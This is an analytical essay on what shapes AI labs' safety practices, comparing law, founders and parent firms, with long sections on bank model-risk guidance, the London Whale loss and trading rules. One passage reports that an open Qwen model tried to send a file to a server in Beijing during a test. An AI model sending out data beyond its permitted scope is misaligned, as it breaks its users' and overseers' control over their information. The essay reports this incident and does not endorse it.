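On 24 October 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in hacking ability but did not reverse it.

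Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) describes much the same approach to Hy4, which Tencent launched on 4 November. Tencent filtered out material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, and limited the model's cybersecurity training to defence. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site drawing on Reuters, adds that the company's own testers found no sign of increased hacking risk and concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent released the weights and a safety evaluation card on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

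Alibaba followed with Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The company had kept training data on finding and fixing flaws, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also kept the model's weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

The three companies disclosed similar measures in just over three weeks, and imitation better explains why they publicized the measures than why they adopted them. Tencent's announcement came eleven days after Moonshot's, which was enough time to copy the announcement but hardly enough to filter the training data of a 770-billion-parameter model and retrain it. Tencent had probably chosen its approach earlier, and both companies were reacting to the same events. Reuters points to a series of AI-driven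 cyberattacks around the world. In mid-October, the Chinese government had also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering software vulnerabilities. That proposal probably came too late to shape the training, unless the companies knew about it in advance. Alibaba had a further reason, because the Canadian AI company Cohere had said in October that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

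None of the three labs has a parent in finance, government or a university, so their convergence alone isn't evidence about origin. DeepSeek, which does have such a parent, joined them in early December with a risk policy whose four categories closely match the EU code's, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). A Beijing engineering professor whom Ma quotes in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, calls the new limits "self-initiated". They may be, but in China an informal word from an official can have much the same effect as a rule, and outsiders would rarely hear of it.

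### Differences under the same law

Labs in the same country differ a lot, which they shouldn't if law and competition made labs alike. Anthropic and xAI are both American but differ greatly. Z.ai is more open about safety than its Chinese peers, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model in the same month that Tencent released its own. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, a French company subject to the EU's rules, last of the nine companies it graded.

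Defenders of the view reply that the law sets only a minimum, and that beyond it a lab does what its size and business allow. A large company can afford a team that works only on biological risks, and a lab that sells access to its models has more reason to guard the weights than one that needs attention from developers. Webster adds that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while also training their next model, which gives them a reason to let others run their current one. In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says the index penalizes open models, because business customers add their own safety controls to them. The timing also matters, because the index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before European regulators were due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

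This reply is reasonable, but "strategy" could be stretched to explain any difference between two labs, including one that came from a parent organization, just as someone who believes in imprinting can always find another sensitive period. The view is only worth testing if its defenders say beforehand which differences it could not explain.

New York's law offers one test of whether law outweighs origin. If it does, labs above the revenue threshold should become more alike in 2027 in how they test models and report incidents, and labs below it should change less. If the larger labs' published documents converge but their conduct varies as much as before, the law will have changed only how they present themselves.

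A fair test of origin compares labs that have different parents but match in country, size, customers and approach to open weights. On this view, the parent should predict nothing about safety practice among such labs. A remaining gap between labs founded by financial firms and those founded by universities would refute the view if it ran in the same direction in several countries and outlasted a new law or a stronger rival. Strong evidence against the view would also come from a lab that adopted a costly safeguard before any rule, incident or competitor gave it a reason to, and kept the safeguard after rivals had dropped theirs.

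## The case that founders and resources decide

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it for about a year. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research first. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up a chance to be first to market, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI, and they could afford to wait because they had just raised $580 million. The lead investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, is unlikely to have been the source of their caution, since his cryptocurrency trading firm collapsed later in 2022 after managing risk very badly.

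In its strongest form, this view treats the parent's industry as incidental. Safety work costs money and delays products, and much of it is still optional, so a lab does it when the people who control the budget think the danger is real. In a young lab those people are the founders. They decide whether to hire a safety team, how many chips it gets and whether its head can delay a release. Founders need both money and concern, because without money they can do little more than write about the danger, and without concern they will spend the money on more chips. On this account High-Flyer matters to DeepSeek as a source of funds, and Liang would have built much the same lab if he had made his money in another industry.

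### What leaders notice

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984), the standard version of this idea among organization researchers, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a firm's strategic choices and performance. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) traces the theory to bounded rationality, the idea that people can't take in everything that bears on a complicated decision. Executives' knowledge and values therefore shape what they notice and how they interpret it. If a test shows that a new model gives half-useful advice about growing a pathogen, one lab head may see an early warning, while another may see only information available in any library.

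In *Upper Echelons Theory* (2016), an entry in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, Hambrick himself counts dozens of studies that support the theory's basic logic. In 1987, he and Sydney Finkelstein had added the important condition that leaders matter most where they have discretion, meaning that rules, owners and old habits leave them room to choose. The founder of a new AI lab who also holds most of the votes has a lot of discretion, unlike the head of an electricity utility.

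Theory also gives a reason to expect large differences between labs. Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* models how managers divide their limited attention. In the model, complex environments lead managers to allocate attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so their firms can behave very differently. These differences shrink in simpler environments. A founder who built a career in safety research might keep noticing safety problems, while one who built a career making models cheaper might keep noticing costs.

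### Managers who changed firms

It is hard to test whether leaders matter, because a firm's habits and its boss usually come as a package. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, got round this by following people who changed jobs. From records of large American companies between 1969 and 1999, they picked out about 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. That gave them around 600 firms. For each company policy, such as how much to borrow, they estimated:

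y_it = α_t + γ_i + βX_it + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_it

Here y is the policy at firm i in year t. The α term captures whatever affected all firms that year, γ captures whatever is constant about the firm, and X covers features that change, such as its size. The λ terms are the managers' effects, grouped into chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The regression can't separate the effect of a manager who never changes firms from the effect of the firm.

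Adding the managers to the equation raised the share of variation it explained (the adjusted R²) by a little over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of companies a firm bought, but only two for leverage. Even so, leverage differed by 0.16 between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the average firm's leverage was 0.34. Managers also seemed to keep their styles when they changed firms. Those whose first firm had one point more leverage than expected tended to have about half a point more at the second. Most chief executives who moved to the same job elsewhere also changed industry, which is consistent with the claim that industry is incidental.

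To check whether boards had already decided on a new policy and then hired someone to match, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had arrived three years early. The link between the manager's two firms almost vanished, so the changes came after the manager did. Bertrand and Schoar still declined to claim that managers caused the changes, because firms don't choose their executives at random. They also left out banks and insurers, so their results don't cover the financial firms whose risk habits are most relevant here.

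### Later criticism

If bosses have personal styles, a firm's policies should shift when one boss dies or falls ill and another takes over. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusual shifts after such departures. An earlier version, which Small (2011) posted on a Harvard Law School forum in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms and found no abnormal changes in growth, investment, leverage or profitability. Policies did change a lot after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards pick a new leader when they want a different policy. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that managers carried their styles from one employer to the next.

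Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the original study in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned the managers to firms where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of the original effect may therefore be a statistical artifact.

The test with fake managers can mislead too. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, built artificial data in which managers mattered, and found that shuffling them often made little difference when few of them had changed firms. He recommends also running the shuffle on simulated data, to learn how large a drop to expect, and checking each dataset and policy separately. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the movement of managers to study how strongly a firm's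 shares follow the wider market. They again report that managers matter, partly through the corporate strategies they choose. Because the method is in dispute, another positive result from it doesn't settle much.

This dispute does not quite apply to AI labs. Founders are like managers who never change firms, since their labs have never existed without them. No board chose them to carry out a policy it already wanted, so they may well have more influence than hired executives. The closest substitute for managers who change jobs is a set of founders who left the same employers and built different labs.

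### Leaving OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Before founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. Anthropic's *Core Views* describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and sets out six lines of research. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its safety teams reflect its "mission and origin as a safety research lab". These teams include some that study models' internal workings and others that look for dangerous abilities.

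But OpenAI gave the institute a similar list, with teams for dangerous capabilities, alignment and oversight. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the same one-sentence statement as Amodei in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The founders' departure produced a lab with somewhat different priorities, but OpenAI still had people working on safety.

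Mistral is a sharper contrast. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Mensch told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was about "creating God", and that he believed in neither God nor AGI. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it noted that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism. It later signed the Seoul commitments but had published no safety framework by mid-2026, although Google DeepMind and Meta both had. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Mistral's leaders the most dismissive of frontier risk among the companies they examined.

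This is evidence that a founder can leave Google DeepMind without keeping its concern about catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that founders can leave Meta without keeping its culture, because Mistral in 2023 looked a lot like the Meta research group that Lample and Lacroix had just left. At Meta they had worked on Llama, whose weights the company shared with researchers, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed fears of extinction.

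Meta has since changed. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. The institute's reviewers noticed more interest in advanced risks after a reshuffle of Meta's leadership. In April 2026 a new version of Meta's framework added loss of control to the risks it covers, but also replaced an instruction not to release high-risk models with one to deploy them with mitigations. Zuckerberg was in charge throughout, and California's SB 53 had taken effect that January, so new leaders are only one possible cause.

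### Money without a safety team

xAI has had plenty of money and a founder who warned about AI's dangers, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Elon Musk called AI probably our biggest existential threat in 2014, co-founded OpenAI the next year, and in March 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. He incorporated xAI that same month, and the company announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026. Its risk framework, dated August 2025, has numerical thresholds for a few risks but no procedure linking those thresholds to release decisions.

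xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff whom outsiders can't see. A former employee's account points the other way. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly criticized the company for not putting safety first while it developed its chatbot Grok, and that it fired him for raising such concerns. He feared, among other things, that Grok would help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes, and Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that a former xAI engineer made similar complaints at a New York City Council hearing. These are allegations, and neither company had commented when the suit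 was first reported.

If Kim is right, a lab can have a worried founder and plenty of money and still neglect safety. One reply is that Musk has an unusual idea of what would make AI safe. When he introduced xAI, he argued that an AI curious enough about the universe would want to keep humanity around, and a founder who believes that has less reason to pay for a team of testers. This reply is fair, but it means we have to know what a founder thinks would make AI safe, as well as how dangerous he thinks it is. As with the other two views, we also have to know this before we look at what the lab does, or the explanation could fit any result.

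There is little evidence on whether safety work grows with money, because labs rarely publish their safety spending or staff numbers. Only Z.ai gave the institute a headcount, reporting ten or more technical staff who work on immediate problems such as blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also reported a full emergency drill in the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a tested ability to withdraw a model version worldwide within 12 hours, so a small team can apparently do these things. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the models the institute examined, though the richest labs could easily pay for them. These trials compare how well people manage a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

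Safety also needs some things that are hard to buy. OpenAI told the institute that OpenAI staff were already using the model widely by the time outside testers finished their work. Waiting for the testers would have taken time more than money. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very capable AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Wealth probably limits how much expensive research a lab can do, but its leaders decide how much it does within that limit.

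Competition can also override founders' intentions. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that companies have a reason to rush out products "even if they have the best intentions" (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Anthropic's founders were still in charge when the company gave up its promise to pause, and nothing suggests that they had stopped worrying about safety.

### Where the founders got their beliefs

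One objection is that founders often learned their beliefs at work. Amodei spent more than four years at OpenAI, which already employed safety researchers, so Anthropic's caution might be OpenAI's own culture, brought over by the people who took it most seriously. OpenAI isn't strictly Anthropic's parent organization, because it didn't found or fund the lab. But if people carry a culture with them, the influence of founders may just be how a new lab inherits an older organization's culture.

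Dates help to separate the founders' own views from OpenAI's influence. Amodei and Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, were at Google in 2016 when they and four colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. They joined OpenAI later, so their interest in safety didn't begin there, though working there may have strengthened it. Musk's warnings about AI also came before OpenAI existed.

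Lasting attitudes can also come from outside any employer. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who began their careers in a recession later ran their firms more conservatively, with less investment and debt, for a similar return on assets. Neither graduates nor their first employers choose the state of the economy. But even this evidence is ambiguous, because different firms may be hiring in a recession, and the young managers could have learned caution from them.

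It would also help to compare labs whose founders left the same employer. If employers shape beliefs, those labs should resemble one another more than they resemble labs with unrelated founders. Anthropic and xAI don't look alike, but the comparison is imperfect because Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and never worked there as a researcher. Founders may also be rebelling against their former employer, like the partner who left Wilson Sonsini, so a few contrasting labs can't show that the employer had no influence.

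The most informative cases would be labs whose parent hired an outsider to start them. Suppose a ministry recruits a scientist from a company abroad to found its AI lab. If the lab handles incidents and release decisions as the ministry's other agencies do, the ministry has shaped it, because the scientist didn't arrive with those habits. If the lab works like the scientist's old company, and stops doing so when a successor arrives from somewhere else, the founder mattered more than the ministry.

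## How banks manage model risk

A large bank runs thousands of models and can't rely on every developer to be careful, so American bank supervisors set out a routine for checking the models. High-Flyer, as a Chinese hedge fund, never had to follow it. But if a lab could inherit anything useful from finance, this routine is a good candidate, and banks have used it long enough to give some idea of whether it changes what people do.

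### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the agencies that supervise American banks, jointly issued guidance on managing model risk on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number on its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. Earlier guidance had concentrated on model validation, meaning checks by people other than a model's builders. SR 11-7 also covered how banks develop and use models, and who is responsible for them.

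The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be a person's judgements, as long as the output is a number. A formula that turns a loan officer's impressions into a credit score is therefore a model, but the loan officer's written opinion isn't.

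Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Its two main sources are error and misuse. A developer may choose the wrong theory, use bad data or make a coding mistake. Even a sound model can be misused. For example, if a bank estimates a model on mortgages to people with proven incomes and then applies it to borrowers who only state their incomes, the results will be wrong even though the calculations are correct. A bank can also misuse a model unintentionally by leaving it unchanged as its customers and markets change.

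The Federal Reserve and OCC list financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as the harms of model risk, all of which fall on the bank. A model that wrongly refused loans to a whole neighbourhood could count as low risk by this definition if nobody noticed, although fair-lending law would still apply.

### One model from proposal to use

A bank's corporate bond desk might want a new model of its value at risk, or VaR. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the desk is expected to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank uses VaR to limit what the desk can hold, so if the model underestimates it, the traders can take bigger positions than the bank intended.

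The developer first states the model's purpose, which is to estimate one-day losses on corporate bonds for use in the desk's limits. She explains her method and its weaknesses in writing, compares it with alternatives and shows that her data, two years of daily bond prices, suit the purpose. Then she tests the model on a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find where it stops working. The agencies ask for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works. They also acknowledge that people who know a model well may not see the point of documenting it, and tell banks to give those people a reason to do so.

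A bank keeps an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of its validations and how long the model should remain valid. Without an inventory, nobody can see that a dozen models depend on the same price feed and would all go wrong together.

A validator who didn't build the model and won't use it now examines it. He first checks its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and the evidence behind it make sense, and finds two problems. Some of the bonds trade about once a week, and the price file repeats the last price on the other days, so these bonds look much steadier than they are. The two years of data were also unusually calm. He runs the model on prices from the autumn of 2008, then changes several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions.

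The developer offers to report a 99.5% VaR instead, to be cautious. The agencies warn against relying on this kind of fix, because an extreme point on a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative. The validator can approve the model, reject it or allow it under tight limits. He allows it for bonds that trade every day and sends it back to the developer for the rest.

The second part of validation, ongoing monitoring, starts when the desk begins to use the model. Staff check that the data feeds are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They benchmark the model against another, perhaps one that is more accurate but too slow to run daily. They also track overrides, cases where people replace the model's figure with their own judgement. If the overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

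Eight months later the desk starts trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that a company will default, and adds them to the model. The code still has no error, but the desk is now using the model for a purpose nobody designed or checked it for. Monitoring ought to catch this. If it doesn't, the next periodic review might, since the 2011 text called for one at least once a year.

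### Counting the bad days

Outcomes analysis, the third part of validation, compares the model's predictions with what happened. For a VaR model, the usual method is a back-test, in which the bank looks back over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and counts the days on which the desk lost more than its VaR. Supervisors call these days exceptions.

If the model is correct, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception. If the days are also independent of one another, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

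P(X = k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The expected number of exceptions is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or about 8%, and the chance of exactly four is about 13%, so a correct model can easily look rather good or rather bad in a given year.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, set rules that sort the results into three zones, like a traffic light. A bank had to hold capital of at least a set multiple of its average VaR, and the multiple rose with the number of exceptions. The table shows the chance of landing in each zone for a correct model and for a bad model whose VaR the desk's losses actually exceed on 2% of days.

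| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Bad model (2% of days) | Multiple of VaR, 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 4 |

A correct model reaches the red zone in about one test in 4,000, so a bank with ten exceptions can't plausibly blame bad luck. A green-zone result is much weaker evidence, because a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of passing. A longer test would only partly help, since the desk's positions and the market may have changed by the time it ends.

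The count also ignores the size of the losses. A daily loss of $11 million and a daily loss of $500 million each count as one exception. Four exceptions in one week also leave the model in the green zone, although a correct model would almost never produce them. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore tell banks to look for clusters of exceptions and to check other points on the distribution as well as the 99% level.

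VaR is also unusually easy to test, because the bank gets a new result every day. If a model predicts defaults on thirty-year mortgages, its developers may leave the bank before anyone knows how accurate it was. For such models, the agencies recommend measures that give early warning, but say these don't replace a proper back-test.

### Who can overrule the developer

Finding that a model uses stale bond prices does little good if the trading desk keeps using it anyway. The agencies' guiding principle is "effective challenge", critical review by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

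A validator has poor incentives if his bonus rises with the desk's profits. He needs enough mathematics to follow the model and enough knowledge of bond trading to be suspicious of a price that never moves. He also needs the authority to restrict the model, and a boss whom the head of trading can't ignore. To judge whether validators have influence, the agencies suggest looking for cases in which a bank changed a model because of validation, which are harder to fake than an organization chart.

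Users can challenge a model too, and traders often know things that a statistician doesn't. But the agencies point out that people rarely object to a result that benefits them. A trading desk will complain immediately if a new model's VaR is too high, but may well be happy with one that is too low, because it gives the desk more room to trade.

The board of directors is responsible for the bank's overall approach to model risk and for keeping that risk within the bank's tolerance. It usually leaves senior managers to run the system and report back on the most significant risks. Internal auditors check that the model inventory is complete, that the validator reviewed the bond model on time, and that he had the skill and standing to report bad news. They don't validate the model again themselves. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Auditing Model Risk Management* likewise gives them a key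 role in judging the whole system.

The 2011 text divides these roles into ownership, controls and compliance, but banks more often speak of three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk and owns the model, here the bond desk. The second is the independent risk managers and validators, who set limits and can restrict the model. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on the other two.

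The three lines of defence protect a bank less than they appear to, because they aren't independent. If each line missed one problem in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three if the misses were independent. But staff in all three read the same documents and work for the same chief executive, and each group may relax because it expects the others to be careful. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system had given banks a false sense of security, partly because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

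### The London Whale

Nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase internally reviewed a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The office also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, in which a London trader had built up positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. In a March 2013 report, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the portfolio's 2012 losses at $6.2 billion or more.

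In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to the new model, which it had been developing for some time. The office's VaR fell by about half, even though the traders hadn't reduced their positions. They added to those positions in the following weeks.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model through a series of Excel spreadsheets and copied data by hand from one to the next. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake halved every movement that went through the formula. The task force thought this error had probably lowered the VaR.

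The bank's reviewers noticed the spreadsheets and described the manual process as error-prone, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it later. They required only limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of the breached limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. The developer had never built a VaR model. The office's own risk managers, who should have been the second line of defense, saw themselves mostly as users of the model.

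The bank's reviewers found one of the model's main weaknesses during validation, but this didn't stop the bank from using the model. Their challenge was weak by the agencies' criteria, because the office wanted a lower figure, the reviewers were under pressure to finish, and nobody with enough standing insisted on waiting.

It is less clear that better validation would have prevented the loss. The traders chose the trades, and the model gave them more room under only one limit, while the portfolio was breaching others as well. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Early that year, another of the bank's measures put the portfolio's possible loss over twelve months at $6.3 billion, which was almost exactly right, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". The bank failed to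 act on good warnings, which was more a failure of risk culture than of mathematics.

In April 2012 JPMorgan publicly reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The OCC had received the bank's reports of the limit breaches when they happened but hadn't followed up. In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to improve how it developed and used models, among other controls, and that September the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators.

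### Stronger risk functions

We know about the London Whale because the loss was enormous. Senate committees don't write reports about bad models that validators stop, so judging validation by famous failures makes it look less useful than it may be. It would be fairer to compare many banks, including those where nothing went wrong.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of the risk function at about seventy large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. The index also included the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's, as a measure of the officer's influence.

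During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns, and smaller falls in their share price on the worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

This is encouraging, but a bank that dislikes risk may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer didn't cause the bank's caution. The bank study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues has a similar problem, since its results could reflect either a lasting culture or a lasting business model. The index also doesn't measure validation directly. A score for a whole bank can miss a weak team in one office, and JPMorgan had come through 2008 better than most of its rivals.

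Other research suggests that checks don't remove the temptation to report a low figure. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the following quarter. A bank that is short of capital gains the most from reporting a low VaR, because this reduces the capital it has to hold, at least until losses exceed VaR often enough to raise the multiple. The pattern was especially strong when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

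This evidence supports having a risk officer with real standing in the organization more than it supports any particular test. A founder who copies a bank's validation forms without giving a risk officer that standing could therefore leave out what made the bank's process work.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7. Its successor, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the general framework of development, validation, monitoring and effective challenge but contains far fewer detailed expectations. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusually complex models may need it too.

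The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. A footnote makes one exception, which lets supervisors act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely or unsoundly. SR 11-7 wasn't a law either, but it had more force in practice than its status suggested, because regulators told all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with it and examiners used it to judge them.

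The old routine created unnecessary work. A formula that forecasts demand for stationery doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that sets trading limits, and the agencies now tell banks to match their effort to how much a model matters. They also define a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method, and exclude simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

Some of the other changes look riskier in light of the London Whale. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the frequency vary. The old text described user-built spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk, but the new one mentions spreadsheets only as a place where the simple calculations it excludes are found. A VaR model run on spreadsheets would still count as a model under the new text.

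The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also accept that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before it is fully validated. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider tighter controls. The 2011 text also allowed early use, but its example was a shortage of data, which is a limitation of the model rather than a business need. The people who want the model are usually the ones who say how urgent that need is. The new wording wouldn't have changed the JPMorgan case, because the reviewers finished their work before the new model took over, but they were under the same kind of business pressure.

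The definition of model risk has also narrowed to cover only adverse financial consequences, so it no longer includes damage to reputation. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would no longer consider reputational risk in bank examinations. Neither the old definition nor the new one includes harm to people outside the bank.

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. It still covers simpler forms of machine learning. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded systems. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk, particularly banks' use of AI.

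The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners to use when reviewing how banks use AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" after an executive order adopted the term. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A crude program that can send payments may need more supervision than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

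*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that some of the older model risk principles may still be useful for AI systems. But a bank may need to adapt how often it validates a system, and how independent the validators are, when the system can give different answers to the same question or an outside supplier keeps updating the model. The framework creates no enforceable standards, so for now each bank decides how much checking an AI agent needs before it can move customers' money.

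## What algorithmic trading failures show about risk culture in quant firms

Neither SR 11-7 nor the Federal Reserve's replacement for it covers quant funds, so a fund can start trading with a new model that no independent validator has seen, unless its managers or investors insist on a check. Funds and other trading firms do face other rules, and they would have a reason to be careful even without them, because a bad model can lose their own money within minutes.

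### Rules for trading firms

The rules depend on what a firm does. A broker with access to an exchange sends orders there, for customers or for itself. A fund manager decides what to buy and sell with investors' money, and usually sends its orders through a broker.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, requires brokers to have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. This includes rejecting individual orders with an unreasonable price or size, according to the SEC's answers to common questions. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

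The rule doesn't apply to everyone who trades. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, it exempts brokers that reach the exchange only through another broker. A hedge fund's broker has to limit the fund's orders, but the fund doesn't have to validate the models that produce them. American fund managers must legally act in their clients' interests, and most need written compliance procedures, but these duties don't specify how to test an algorithm.

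The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, are much more specific. An investment firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it under preset limits, such as a limit on the value of its orders. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. Its risk managers must write a validation report every year. Fund managers generally have to comply only if they trade as direct members or participants of an exchange.

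Under China's programme-trading rules, in force since October 2024, a quant fund must report its accounts, the source of its money and its type of strategy before it begins automated trading, and the exchanges watch for sudden bursts of orders. Officials worry mainly about disruption to the market and unfairness to small investors. In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges restricted trading by Lingjun, a large quant fund, for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the market's opening. High-Flyer's regulators therefore pay more attention to what a fund does to the market than to whether its models are sound.

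### Precautions without a rule

Many trading firms take similar precautions without being asked. A researcher typically tests a new strategy on past prices, then runs it with simulated money, and then with a small amount of real money. If the results are close to what the researcher predicted, the firm puts more money into the strategy. A position limit caps how much the strategy can hold, and a loss limit stops it from trading if it loses more than a set amount.

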